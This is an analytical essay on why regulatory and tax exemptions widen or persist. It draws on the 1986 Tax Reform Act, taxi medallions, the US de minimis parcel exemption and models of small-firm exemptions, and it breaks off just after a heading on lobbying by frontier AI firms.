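Suppose the parliament of 100 members is voting on a smoke filter rule for 1,000 furnaces. The sponsor has 40 votes and needs 51. Each industry in the table influences some of the other members, who will support the bill if it exempts that industry.

| Industry | Furnaces | Votes it can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Bakeries | 50 | 8 |
| Potteries | 100 | 4 |
| Steelworks | 300 | 9 |
| Glassworks | 20 | 0 |

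The smallest concession that will pass the bill is to exempt the bakeries and the potteries. That brings 12 votes and leaves 850 furnaces under the rule, assuming that none of the original supporters defect. Exempting the glassworks would do the least harm, but they get no exemption because they have no votes to offer. The bakeries, potteries and steelworks could have blocked the bill by refusing to bargain separately, but once the first two have their exemptions, the steelworks oppose it alone and lose.

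Mehrotra and Bayer (2019), in *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform*, describe a bargain of this kind in the US Tax Reform Act of 1986. Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House tax committee, kept the deduction for state and local taxes, a concession they consider essential to getting the bill through his committee. In 2017, Senate leaders planned to limit the same deduction drastically, but under pressure from Senator Susan Collins of Maine, they let people keep deducting property taxes and capped the total at $10,000 a year. The Senate passed that bill 51 to 48.

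### Guarding the line

Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, expected industry to welcome his attempts to remove costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) recalled that some firms were afraid he would succeed. He explained this using laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because the bars can't compete with them that day. Politicians can justify the laws with the Baptists' arguments while taking the bootleggers' money.

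Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argues that social regulation lasts when both groups support it. The bootleggers care most about the details. They want the law to stop licensed bars from selling alcohol, but not to stop people from drinking it.

A firm with an exemption can be in the bootleggers' position. Yandle thought that lighter pollution limits for existing plants gave their owners a "cartel-like advantage". Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Yandle's favourite example is a 1977 requirement that every new coal-fired power plant install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because it took away much of the advantage of low-sulphur coal from the West.

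Yandle also cites the protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to protect the owl, but the protections also put more than 5 million acres of federal timberland out of loggers' reach. Lumber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser's profit for the first quarter of 1992 was 81 percent higher than a year earlier. A company can therefore gain from a rule that restricts it, though this example doesn't show that Weyerhaeuser lobbied for the rule.

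In Macedoni and Weinberger's model (*Lobbying for Regulations*, 2024), large firms gain from a stricter rule if it mainly raises fixed costs, which don't depend on how much a firm produces. Such a rule drives out smaller competitors, and the remaining firms take over their customers. If the rule only adds to the cost of each unit, neither large nor small firms want it.

To test this, they classified more than 30,000 US lobbying reports as supporting or opposing stricter regulation, using a machine-learning tool that they trained on about 3,000 reports they had read themselves. Larger firms were more likely to support stricter rules, especially in concentrated industries. Firms with a lot of debt or fixed capital were more likely to oppose them, perhaps because they find it harder to adapt. The tool will have misread some reports, and supporting a strict rule is not quite the same as defending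 an exemption. But firms do both for the same reason, which is that their rivals bear more of the cost.

The motive can lead an exempt firm to seek a wider exemption for itself while opposing one for anyone else. Suppose a firm sells 1 million units a year and saves $10 on each because it is exempt. If its regulated rivals set the market price, it keeps the full $10 million. Exempting all the rivals would lower the price by $10 and wipe out this gain, so the firm would pay up to $10 million a year to prevent it. If the firm also sells 500,000 units a year of a second product that the rule still covers, and complying costs $10 a unit, extending its exemption to that product would be worth $5 million a year to it.

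Holders of an exemption may also admit newcomers to protect it. If Congress has a 20 percent chance of repealing the exemption in a given year, the firm's expected gain falls from $10 million to $8 million. Letting in a few newcomers might lower the price by $1 and the gain to $9 million, but also bring in enough political support to cut the risk of repeal to 5 percent. The firm's expected gain would then be $8.55 million, so it should welcome them. If the risk had been 10 percent without newcomers, the firm would have expected $9 million and kept them out. Opponents who threaten an exemption but can't end it may therefore help to widen it.

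| | The holder defends the line | The holder presses for more |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Newcomers would sell to the same customers | Newcomers would serve other markets |
| Security | Repeal is unlikely | Repeal is a real threat, and newcomers would bring votes |
| The holder's other business | All of it is already exempt | Some of it is still regulated |
| Source of profit | Being one of a few exempt sellers | Selling to exempt customers |

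The last row covers cases such as the accredited investor test. An investment fund that sells to accredited investors gains when more people qualify, and existing accredited investors lose little when others join them. They therefore have less reason to keep the exemption narrow than the small refiners who held the lead allowance, because those refiners competed with one another.

Firms that defend their protection can also turn against it. Yandle lists new technology, population shifts and unexpected changes in costs among the possible causes. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, lost interest in its privileges when microwave, computer and satellite technology opened markets with more room for growth, which its regulators barred it from entering.

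### The transitional gains trap

An exemption can last even when it no longer earns its holders more than an ordinary return. Tullock (1975) called this the "transitional gains trap". Suppose a law exempts one old factory from a rule that costs each of its competitors $1 million a year. If investors expect a 5 percent return, the exemption adds $20 million to the price of the factory. Whoever owns the factory when the law passes can sell it and keep the $20 million. The buyer saves $1 million a year but has paid $20 million for the exemption, so earns only an ordinary return. If the government then ends the exemption, the buyer loses $20 million without ever having had a windfall.

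Taxi licences show how hard it is to get out of the trap. According to the D.C. Office of the Chief Financial Officer, cities have typically issued taxi medallions, the permits to operate a cab, for much less than they were later worth. The first holders got the gains, and later drivers borrowed to buy medallions at the full price. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, argued that New York could not deregulate its cabs because this would wipe out the savings of drivers who owned medallions. Phasing out the system would not help much either, since nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose its value. Kay saw more promise in a Dublin scheme that gave established operators new licences, which they could sell to newcomers as partial compensation for the extra competition.

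Kay considered the harm from such licensing irreversible, but medallion owners lost most of their money anyway. Medallions sold for over $1 million each at their peak, according to the Robert Schalkenbach Foundation, and prices collapsed in late 2014. At a 2019 auction of 16 medallions, three sold for under $140,000 and nobody bid for the rest. By then ride-hailing companies such as Uber were carrying passengers in New York without medallions, so customers could go elsewhere even though the trap had kept the city from abolishing the privilege.

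The same thing can happen with tax breaks for ordinary households. Homeowners in the United States can deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income, so buyers will pay more for a house. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Flat Taxes and the Limits to Reform* (1984) explains that sellers raise their prices to capture some of the benefit, and in some markets may capture all of it. If the deduction saves a buyer $3,000 a year and this adds $50,000 to the price, the buyer is no better off than without it, but would still lose $50,000 in house value if the deduction ended.

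Gains can also disappear when people crowd in to share them. *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (Tullock 1986) gives the example of South Carolina's state university. Its first students gained a great deal because few people in the state had degrees. Enrolment then grew until the last student admitted gained no more from attending than from starting work. The gains from an exemption that anyone can qualify for may disappear in the same way. Fuel blenders competed away part of the allowance's value by spending money to become "refiners", and then had that investment to protect.

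### Why having an exemption makes it easier to keep

The common explanation that exemptions last because their beneficiaries form a lobby to defend them is incomplete, as Coate and Morris pointed out in *Policy Persistence* (1995, published as an article in 1999). A group strong enough to defend an exemption should also have been strong enough to win it in the first place. To show that the exemption itself makes a difference, we need to explain how having it changes the group's position.

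Their answer is that firms spend money they can't recover to take advantage of a policy. In their model, a firm can work in either of two sectors, and the government can adopt a policy that favours one of them. For an exemption, the model might work as follows, with all amounts in millions of dollars a year. A firm earns 10 from a regulated product. It could earn 14 from another product if the government exempts that product, but only 6 otherwise. Switching between products costs 2. The exemption costs the public 9, and the politician who decides will accept a loss of $2 to the country for each $1 of campaign contributions.

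| | Firm still makes the regulated product | Firm has already switched |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the exemption to the firm | 14 − 2 − 10 = 2 | 14 − (10 − 2) = 6 |
| Net loss to the country | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Contribution the politician needs | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Outcome | No exemption | Exemption |

A firm that has not yet switched will not pay 3.5 for an exemption worth 2. But if an earlier government granted the exemption for a year and the firm switched, the exemption is now worth 6 to it and costs only 1.5 to keep. Losing the exemption would mean paying to switch back, so the firm values it more and keeping it causes less waste. Having already switched always raises what the firm would pay by twice the cost of switching, so the earlier exemption would make no difference if switching were free.

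The model therefore predicts that exemptions will last longest where firms have invested most in using them. This prediction depends on only the firm lobbying. The public loses 9 a year and the firm gains at most 6, so an organised public would outbid it. Coate and Morris also point out that a government may refuse a temporary exemption that would benefit everybody at first, because it correctly expects that it could not end the exemption later.

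### The Tax Reform Act of 1986

The best-known attempt to remove many exemptions at once is the Tax Reform Act of 1986. Economists had argued since the 1920s that an income tax should cover nearly all income at low rates, and two Treasury reports in 1984 and 1985 turned the idea into proposals. President Reagan backed them, and the Act passed by 292 votes to 136 in the House and 74 to 23 in the Senate. It cut the top rate of personal income tax from 50 to 28 percent and the corporate rate to 34 percent. To make up the lost revenue, it abolished or restricted dozens of tax breaks. The sponsors insisted that the bill leave total revenue unchanged, so anyone who wanted to save a tax break had to propose another way to raise the same amount.

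The table shows the fate of some of the main changes. The savings are estimates in 1990 dollars that Mehrotra and Bayer report.

| Tax break | What the Act did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for business investment | Abolished it (saving $25.6 billion) | Congress has not restored the general credit but has allowed faster write-offs |
| Losses from "passive" investments, often tax shelters | Limited them ($10.9 billion) | The limits remain |
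| Deduction for second earners | Abolished it ($8.6 billion) | Congress has not restored it |
| Deductions for interest, including on consumer debt | Restricted them ($8.4 billion) | Congress restored a deduction for student loans in 1997 and a temporary one for some car loans in 2025 |
| Deduction for retirement savings | Restricted it ($6.0 billion) | Congress added new kinds of account in 1997 |
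| Lower tax rate on capital gains | Abolished it ($2.6 to $5.9 billion) | It returned under a 1990 law, and Congress cut the rate in 1997 and 2003 |
| Deduction for state and local sales taxes | Abolished it | It returned in 2004 as an alternative to deducting state income tax |

The lower tax rate on capital gains, the profit from selling assets, returned without a direct decision to restore it. In 1990 Congress raised the top rate on other income from 28 to 31 percent to reduce the budget deficit, but left the rate on capital gains at 28. A 1993 law raised the top rate again, to 39.6 percent, which widened the gap to almost 12 points.

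Economists call the revenue that governments give up through such provisions "tax expenditures", because a tax break can do the same job as a subsidy. Mehrotra and Bayer report that US tax expenditures fell from 8.7 percent of GDP in 1985 to 6 percent in 1988, then rose to 7.5 percent by 2002. Fichtner and Feldman (2011), in *When Are Tax Expenditures Really Spending?*, put them at 8.6 percent in 2008, which would mean that almost all of the reduction had been reversed. But their *Lessons from the 1986 Tax Reform Act* (2011) gives a series that falls from just under 10 percent before the Act to under 6 percent in 1989 and recovers to just under 8 percent in 2008, which would mean that only about half of the reduction had been reversed.

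Both series overstate how much the exemptions themselves changed, because a deduction is worth more when tax rates are high. Deducting $1,000 saved a taxpayer in the top bracket $500 before the Act, $280 just after it and $396 from 1993 on. The deduction's value therefore fell by 44 percent and then regained more than half of the loss, without any change to the deduction itself.

### Why the reform came apart

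In *Tax Reform Unraveling*, Graetz (2007) concluded that the Act's changes had been "neither revolutionary nor stable", and that tax experts had come to see the Act as a failed promise. Mehrotra and Bayer, who draw on his work, give four reasons why the changes did not last. The Act never had much public support, and it did nothing about the deficit, which grew from $150 billion in 1987 to $221 billion in 1990. Both parties found tax breaks a popular way to pursue their goals. The country also kept relying on an income tax that many people resented, instead of adding a tax on consumption. Mehrotra and Bayer acknowledge that Congress might have added many exemptions to a consumption tax too.

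The deficit explains the higher rates better than it explains the new tax breaks, which made the deficit worse. The political scientist Eric Patashnik offers a more useful explanation of the tax breaks in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), a study of what happens to major reforms after they pass. As Mehrotra and Bayer summarise his argument, a reform lasts if it changes institutions in ways that hold back later lobbying. The 1986 Act removed tax breaks but left the same few congressional committees in charge of granting them, and made it no harder to create new ones. Lobbyists also stayed in Washington after the single vote that had brought the Act's supporters together.

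The budget process makes this easier. Fichtner and Feldman note that a new tax break often goes unmonitored once officials build it into their revenue forecasts, whereas many spending programmes need new funding every year. They also cite the law professor Edward Zelinsky, who defended the tax committees by arguing that members with varied interests are harder to capture than members of a specialised committee. Farm groups gave the average member of the Senate Agriculture Committee over seven times as much as the average member of the tax-writing Finance Committee. This is a good argument for giving subsidies through the tax code rather than through the farm committee, but it doesn't explain why tax breaks grew back.

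The Act also failed to win over the public it was meant to benefit. Between 1986 and 1990, the share of Americans who told Gallup it had made the distribution of taxes fairer fell from 27 to 9 percent, while the share who said it had made the distribution less fair rose from 20 to 37 percent. So few people liked the reform that a politician was unlikely to lose many votes by restoring a tax break.

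Some scholars, including McChesney, have suggested that legislators gained from the unravelling, because taking tax breaks away let Congress offer them again to groups that would pay to get them back. The growth in temporary tax breaks fits this account. In 1985 the tax code had 25 due to expire, and in 2010 it had 141 due to expire within two years. Each one gave its beneficiaries a reason to keep lobbying. But legislators also like temporary tax breaks because they look cheaper in budget forecasts, so the increase alone does not show what Congress intended.

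### What survived, and the laws of 2017 and 2025

Mehrotra and Bayer use "unravelling" to mean a substantial retreat, not a full reversal, and parts of the Act have lasted. The top rate has never returned to 50 percent, the limits on tax shelters are still in force, and most interest on consumer debt is still not deductible.

The largest tax breaks also survived, because the Act had left them alone. Fichtner and Feldman argue that it removed only the most politically vulnerable ones and kept those with the strongest support, including the mortgage-interest deduction and the exclusion for employer-provided health insurance. In 2010 these two cost 0.63 and 1.09 percent of GDP, respectively.

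Tullock's argument suggests one reason for the difference. Ending the mortgage deduction would reduce the value of houses that people already own. Ending the investment credit made new machines more expensive, but firms lost nothing on machines they had already bought and claimed the credit for. Reformers may therefore find it easier to abolish exemptions that reward a new decision than those that have become part of an asset's price.

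The 2017 tax law cut the top personal rate to 37 percent and the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent, with less effort to remove tax breaks. In 2019 Mehrotra and Bayer expected it to be unstable too, and thought the $10,000 cap on deducting state and local taxes might be the first of its base-broadening measures to be rolled back. They were partly right. The tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025 raised the cap to $40,000 until 2029 for all but high earners, and created temporary deductions for tips, overtime pay and interest on loans for new cars assembled in the United States, but it also made most of the 2017 cuts in personal rates permanent.

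The 2017 law indirectly reduced the use of an old tax break, the mortgage interest deduction. Taxpayers can either list their deductions or take a standard amount, and the law nearly doubled the standard amount. Many homeowners then no longer saved money by listing their mortgage interest. Most of them had no reason to object, because Congress had offered them something better. The 2025 law made this change permanent as well.

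### Giving someone a reason to defend the rule

If reforms erode because no particular group defends them, one remedy is to give a group a reason to do so. In *Making Impossible Tax Reform Possible*, Tahk (2013) proposed that Congress earmark more taxes, reserving the revenue from each for a particular purpose, as many states do. If a fuel tax pays for roads, then an exemption for farm vehicles takes money from road builders, who are well organised and will notice. In Wilson's terms, earmarking turns client politics into interest-group politics.

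Tahk later tested the idea on 1,497 earmarked state taxes between 1997 and 2005. She scored each tax by how concentrated its costs and benefits were, and allowed for the size of each state's economy and revenue. Taxes with scattered costs and concentrated benefits raised more money over time, as the theory predicts, and taxes with the opposite pattern raised less. Theodore Seto, who reviewed the study on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, called it the first rigorous support for Wilson's prediction but found the scoring subjective. He did not see why education, which benefits large numbers of voters, should count as a concentrated benefit.

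The study also measured revenue rather than the breadth of the tax base, and revenue can rise when legislators raise the rate. Earmarked taxes brought in 58 percent more in 2005 than in 1997, but the US economy also grew by about 50 percent over those years, before adjusting for inflation.

Earmarking may also give its beneficiaries less than promised. A study by George Crowley and Adam Hoffer for the Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours free markets, found that earmarking does not effectively raise spending on the chosen purpose but does raise other government spending. If legislators respond to a $100 million school tax by cutting $100 million from the schools' ordinary budget, the schools gain nothing. If the schools expect legislators to make up any shortfall in the tax, they have little reason to fight an exemption from it.

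Federal experience is also mixed. The Tax Policy Center's *Could Earmarking Taxes Help Reduce the Federal Deficit?* notes that taxes people associate with popular benefits have largely escaped major cuts. It also describes how Kansas reversed much of a 2012 package of tax cuts after budget shortfalls led to unpopular spending cuts, which suggests that voters can defend a tax once they see what it pays for. Earmarking has protected the payroll tax, the largest earmarked federal tax, from repeal, but the tax still excludes employer-provided health insurance, which is the biggest gap in its base.

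Wansley (2015), in *Virtuous Capture*, proposes something similar for regulation. Where a powerful industry can block a justified rule, he suggests that governments build up other businesses that would profit from it. For example, Congress probably couldn't pass a carbon tax over the opposition of fossil fuel companies, but it could subsidise clean energy firms until they were strong enough to lobby for one. He also suggests drawing support from insurers, who pay fewer claims when products are safer, and lawyers, who gain from rules that people can sue over.

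Wansley gives three reasons why an industry able to block the tax might not block the subsidy. Its managers and lobbyists may care too little about distant threats, an industry that dominates Congress may be weaker in some states, and winning a subsidy takes less influence than imposing a tax on someone else.

Recruiting private interests has risks. They will support a rule only while it is profitable for them, and they will want to shape its details, as the eastern coal producers did with scrubbers. A clean energy firm might support a carbon tax and still ask for an exemption for its own factories. The strategy also takes time. Congress greatly expanded clean energy subsidies in 2022, but the 2025 tax law cut many of them short, including those for wind and solar power, despite the industry's lobbying. After three years, these firms could not fully protect their own subsidies, let alone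 win a carbon tax.

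## How well the theory is supported, and the rival explanations

Organised groups can lose, as the clean energy firms did in 2025. Exemptions also sometimes widen for reasons other than lobbying. The original rule may have covered too much, technology may have changed, or small firms may bear heavier costs than legislators expected. Any of these could produce the widening that public choice theorists attribute to lobbying.

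### Widening as correction

Rule writers can't foresee every case. Suppose the smoke filter rule turns out to cover a museum that lights an old furnace twice a year. Exempting the museum does almost no harm, and neither does exempting the next unusual case, so the list of exemptions could grow for years while the rule improves.

Exemptions may widen because officials are correcting rules that cover too much. But rules can also cover too little, and if both mistakes were equally common and officials corrected them equally quickly, exemptions would shrink as often as they grew. The correction explanation works best if legislators deliberately write broad rules and plan to exempt harmless cases later. Growth should then slow as those cases run out, and later exemptions should do no more harm than earlier ones. If lobbying drove the growth, there would be no reason to expect either pattern.

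New technology can widen an exemption even when nobody changes the rule. A limit meant for the occasional parcel from abroad covers a different kind of trade once shoppers can order from foreign factories on their phones. In such cases, public choice theory can explain, at most, why nobody changed the limit.

The argument about small firms starts from fixed costs, such as a smokestack scrubber that costs the same to install however much smoke passes through it. In *Does Size Matter?* (2004), law professor Steven Bradford reviewed studies of compliance costs and concluded that many rules cost small firms more per unit of output. One study estimated that firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal rules in 2000, 60 percent more than larger firms. A 1986 study of pollution control found no substantial advantage for large firms, but suggested this might be because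 small firms were already exempt, in law or in practice.

The benefits of a rule usually rise with the size of the firm, because a factory that makes more also pollutes more. If a rule costs a firm a fixed amount *F* plus *a* for each unit of output, and brings a benefit of *b* per unit, Bradford's formula exempts firms whose output is below:

*F* / (*b* − *a*)

The law professor Richard Pierce objected that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harm that rules aim to prevent. Bradford answered that some firms would still be too small to justify the fixed cost, so the objection affects how large the exemption should be but does not remove the case for one.

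Bradford was less confident once he counted the costs of the exemption itself. In a companion article (Bradford 2004), he argued that an exemption is efficient only if regulating the exempt firms would cost more than the benefit of regulating them plus the costs of the exemption. Those costs include defining who qualifies, enforcing the limit, and dealing with firms that restructure to qualify.

### When an exemption for small firms makes things worse

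Bradford's formula compares costs and benefits for a firm of a given size. Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017) lets firms respond to the rule. In his model, every unit of output does some harm, and more if the firm is exempt. Firms may shrink to qualify for an exemption, or close if they can't afford to comply.

Suppose a kiln does $6 of harm per unit it makes without a filter and $2 with one. A filter costs $1,600 a year, whatever the kiln's output. A filter prevents $4 of harm per unit, so Bradford's formula exempts kilns that make fewer than 400 units. The table compares a rule that covers every kiln with a rule that exempts kilns making up to 400 units. The large kiln could earn $4,800 if it cut its output to 400.

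| | Small kiln | Medium kiln | Large kiln |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and profit with no rule | 100 units, $300 | 300 units, $1,800 | 800 units, $6,400 |
| Rule for every kiln | Closes | Buys a filter: profit $200, harm $600 | Buys a filter: profit $4,800, harm $1,600 |
| Rule with the exemption | Stays open: profit $300, harm $600 | Stays open: profit $1,800, harm $1,800 | Shrinks to 400 units: profit $4,800, harm $2,400 |
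| What the exemption adds to profit minus harm | −$300 | +$400 | −$800 |

Bradford's formula handles the medium kiln well, because that kiln would buy a filter that costs more than the harm it prevents. The small kiln would close instead of buying a filter, which would lose $300 of profit and prevent $600 of harm. It looks like an even better candidate for exemption than the medium kiln only when the $1,600 price of a filter is compared with the $400 of harm the filter would prevent.

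The large kiln earns the same either way, because shrinking to qualify for the exemption saves it $1,600 on the filter and gives up $1,600 of profit. If it takes the exemption, the only net effect is the extra $800 of harm. In an industry with one small kiln, one large kiln and three medium ones, the exemption is worth $100 overall.

Now suppose the price of a filter rises to $2,000. The exemption, which was worth $100, now loses $700, even though the higher price raises Bradford's cut-off to 500 units and seems to strengthen the case for an exemption. The medium kilns would close if they had to comply, which would lose $1,800 of profit and prevent $1,800 of harm at each, so exempting them gains nothing. The exemption still loses $300 on the small kiln, and it loses $400 on the large one.

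Kaplow shows that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a wider exemption, and that having no exemption can be best however high those costs are. The public can also benefit when a firm shrinks to qualify. If filters cut harm only to $4 a unit, the large kiln's move to 400 units would reduce its harm from $3,200 to $2,400.

The model holds prices fixed, so customers lose nothing when a kiln closes, and it ignores what happens to the workers. Kaplow expects that flexible prices would usually make the effects on output smaller without reversing them. If he is right, evidence that a rule burdens small firms most is not enough to justify exempting them, because we also need to know how much harm they do and whether the rule would make them close. But a legislator who thought the burden was reason enough would widen the exemption in good faith, so a harmful exemption is not in itself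 a sign of lobbying.

### A limit that rose from $1 to $800

The US "de minimis" exemption, which let people import low-value parcels without paying duty, widened for different reasons at different times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Imports and the Section 321 (De Minimis) Exemption* (2025), Congress created it in 1938, with a limit of $1, so that customs officers would not spend more collecting a duty than the duty was worth.

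By 1948 it cost customs $1.59 to handle a piece of mail, and in the early 1950s the Treasury asked for a limit of $10. Dozens of American manufacturers and retailers wrote to the Senate to object. A jewellers' group presented advertisements that British firms had placed in American newspapers and magazines, and plant nurseries warned that inspectors would miss pests in small packages. Only an airline association supported the change. The Treasury then lowered its request to $3, but Congress left the limit at $1.

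| Year | New limit | Old limit adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $5 | $4.63 |
| 1993 | $200 | $11.07 |
| 2015 | $800 | $328.15 |

The 1978 increase looks like pure correction. It roughly matched inflation and drew little debate. Officials expected that raising this and related limits would lose $4 million in revenue and save $7 million in collection costs.

Inflation can't account for the later increases. In 1993 a House committee cited inflation and the growing number of low-value shipments, but the new limit was about 18 times what inflation alone would have required. Congress also made the limit a minimum instead of a maximum, so the Treasury could no longer set a lower one. By 2015 Congress had come to see the exemption as a way to promote trade, and it justified that year's increase by the economic benefits to businesses and consumers. Legislators who sincerely favoured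 freer trade would have raised the limit, and so would legislators who wanted to please importers.

The number of exempt parcels rose from 153 million in 2015 to more than a billion in 2023. Raising the limit to $800 seems to explain only part of this growth. The average parcel in 2023 was worth $54, so no more than 27 percent could have been worth $200 or more. At least 730 million would therefore have qualified under the old $200 limit, almost five times the 2015 total.

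The growth mostly fits the technology explanation. In *The Value of De Minimis Imports* (2024), Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal report that exempt imports grew from $0.05 billion in 2012 to $54.5 billion in 2023, and link the growth to online platforms that connect foreign producers with shoppers. The tariffs on Chinese goods that began in 2018 probably also contributed by making the exemption more valuable. About 64 percent of exempt shipments between 2018 and 2021 came from China, according to the US International Trade Commission (USITC).

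How large the exemption had become depends on the measure. Exempt parcels made up only 1.5 percent of US imports by value in 2023. But they made up 94 percent of import transactions, according to customs figures cited by a House committee chairman whom the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) quotes.

### Telling capture from correction

Stigler thought economists should deduce a policy's true purpose from its effects, so he might have treated online retailers' gains from the 2015 increase as evidence about why Congress passed it. Carpenter and Moss (2014) reject this method in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They quote the economist Roger Noll's point that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

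An industry can benefit from a decision because officials made a mistake, because of a coincidence, or because the decision also served the public. Carpenter and Moss therefore want proof of what the industry intended and did, as well as of what it gained. For example, large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to US limits on cotton dust in factories, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they now valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss criticise this inference because inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any US law could also explain why the firms stopped asking.

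Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, comes closest to meeting their standard. In 1975 a Justice Department official told the Senate that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the firms they were supposed to regulate. But Carpenter and Moss still found reason to doubt that the airlines had caused the Board's behaviour.

The 2005 fracturing exemption, which gas producers lobbied for, meets more of the standard than most. To complete the case, someone would have to show that it made the public worse off. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested measuring the public interest by the statute's intent. This helps when an agency stretches a law, but not when Congress itself writes the exemption, as it did for fracturing and for parcels.

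Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good. On this view, proof that lobbyists widened an exemption is usually a reason to repair the rule rather than abolish it.

Researchers can at least look for patterns that either lobbying or correction would produce, but not both. The table shows three such tests, applied to cases that offer some evidence.

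| Case | Did grants follow donations or evidence? | Did the extension follow lobbying or new data? | Did new officials decide differently under the same text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions from tariffs on Chinese goods | Both, but the official list of strategic goods mattered most | No extension to test | Only one administration studied |
| Exclusions from steel and aluminium tariffs | No effect of donations found | No extension to test | Only one administration studied |
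| Small refineries | For 2018, officials gave more than their advisers recommended | Unclear, because Congress also loosened the test | Yes |
| Fracturing | No individual grants | Lobbying | No individual grants |
| Parcel limit, 1978 | No individual grants | Data on inflation and costs | No individual grants |
| Accredited investors | No individual grants | Neither, because inflation did most of the work | No individual grants |

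The China tariff exclusions, where donations affected approvals, support the theory best. The 1978 parcel limit and the investor test fit the rival explanations better. None of the cases clearly supports the theory on all three tests.

A change in outcomes under new officials shows that the legal text leaves room for discretion, which lobbying needs, but it doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change. Approvals of refinery exemptions swung with the party in power, but officials who honestly disagreed about whether refineries recover their costs would produce the same swing.

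Timing is ambiguous too, because lobbyists often supply the new data. A better test would compare submissions of similar quality from firms that want an exemption and from opponents. If officials responded only to the firms, correction would be a poor explanation. Haeder and Yackee found that White House reviews changed rules more often when only business groups lobbied. This comes close to such a test, but their study did not control for the quality of the arguments.

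### The exemptions nobody follows

The well-known cases are a poor sample, because people write about an exemption after it has grown wide enough to defeat the rule. Suppose a country has 1,000 exemptions, and over 20 years 100 widen, 100 narrow and 800 barely change. If journalists and scholars describe 30 of those that widened and 3 of those that narrowed, readers will find ten times as many cases of widening as of narrowing, and they might look for a theory to explain a difference that comes only from which cases were described.

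A fair test would choose exemptions without regard to what later happened to them. A researcher could list every exemption in the laws that Congress passed in 1990, then record each later amendment, reinterpretation and repeal. The share of activity that each exemption covers would be harder to find. Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, writing on a University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog (2021), mention studies that documented the growth of words such as "must" and "shall" in US regulations. Their own count of words that lift obligations covers only one point in time, and no comparable record tracks individual exemptions over time.

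Totals across all exemptions partly avoid the bias of looking only at those that grew, because they also include those that shrank. The recovery of US tax expenditures after the 1986 reform supports the idea of steady pressure to widen exemptions, but this evidence comes from only one tax code.

### When the exemption loses

In March 2024 a coalition formed to end the parcel exemption. It included manufacturers, trade unions, police groups and families of people who had died from fentanyl, which smugglers sent in small parcels (Brotherton-Bunch, 2024, *New Coalition Aims to Close Trade Loophole Exploited by SHEIN and Temu*). Specialty Fabrics Review lists bicycle dealers and textile makers among the members. The families could be Yandle's Baptists, and the manufacturers his bootleggers.

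President Trump ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong on 2 May 2025 (Fredly, 2025, *$1 Billion Collected Since Low-Cost Shipments Loophole Closed, CBP Says*). In July he signed an order ending it for all countries from 29 August. Congress separately voted to repeal the exemption permanently, but only from 2027, to give businesses time to prepare.

Detroit Axle, a car parts distributor, sued over the president's earlier date. The trade court ruled for the government on 13 August 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump allowed to suspend de minimis exemption, U.S. court rules* (2026). The journalist 卜, in *美法院裁定特朗普有权对800美元以下商品征税，去年已征逾10亿美元*, explains that the court treated the exemption as a privilege the president could withdraw, and so distinguished it from the tariffs the Supreme Court had struck down in February 2026.

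Olson's theory can explain the end of the de minimis exemption, because the textile makers on the winning side were organised, while the losers included millions of shoppers who each lost only a little. American Action Forum's *Destroying De Minimis*, which argues for keeping the exemption, describes these buyers as mainly low-income households.

The reversal counts against the stronger claim that exemptions are hard to remove once firms depend on them, but this exemption was vulnerable for several reasons. Its growth created opponents, because trade worth $54.5 billion a year threatens far more domestic producers than trade worth $0.05 billion. Many of the sellers were abroad and had few American employees to speak for them. The president could also suspend the exemption by order, without a majority in Congress, and doing so suited his wider tariff policy.

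Agencies have also acted against organised industries on behalf of the general public. Steven Croley, a law professor, describes several examples in *Regulation and Public Interests* (2008), including the EPA's stricter limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997, the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco in 1996, and the Forest Service's restrictions on building roads in national forests. Croley argues that administrative procedure makes this possible. Agencies gather evidence in public and have to defend their reasons in court, which gives them some independence from legislators and lobbies.

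Croley chose his examples to show that such outcomes are possible, so they are open to the same objection as the well-known cases of exemption creep. They also concern new restrictions, and an agency that can impose a rule may still be unable to defend it over decades. The Supreme Court struck down the FDA's tobacco rule in 2000, and Congress did not give the agency clear authority over tobacco until 2009.

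These cases suggest that the theory fails when a wider exemption hurts rivals who are already organised, when its beneficiaries have little political weight, or when an official has the power and a reason to end it. The theory does better when the beneficiaries are few and well connected, the decisions are technical, and the losers don't know what is happening. Opponents who find out late can still win if they are organised. The jewellers learned of the proposed $10 parcel limit only after the House had passed it, but the bill still stalled in the Senate.

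## Frontier AI: who would gain from wider exemptions and who would resist

Frontier AI seems to fit the theory well, because only a few companies build the most capable models and each has a lot to lose from a strict law. Ball (2025) argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the small number of firms makes the frontier easier to monitor by law. The small number also makes it easier for the firms to organise. But the firms want different things, and their opponents have already beaten them more than once.

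### What the firms have at stake

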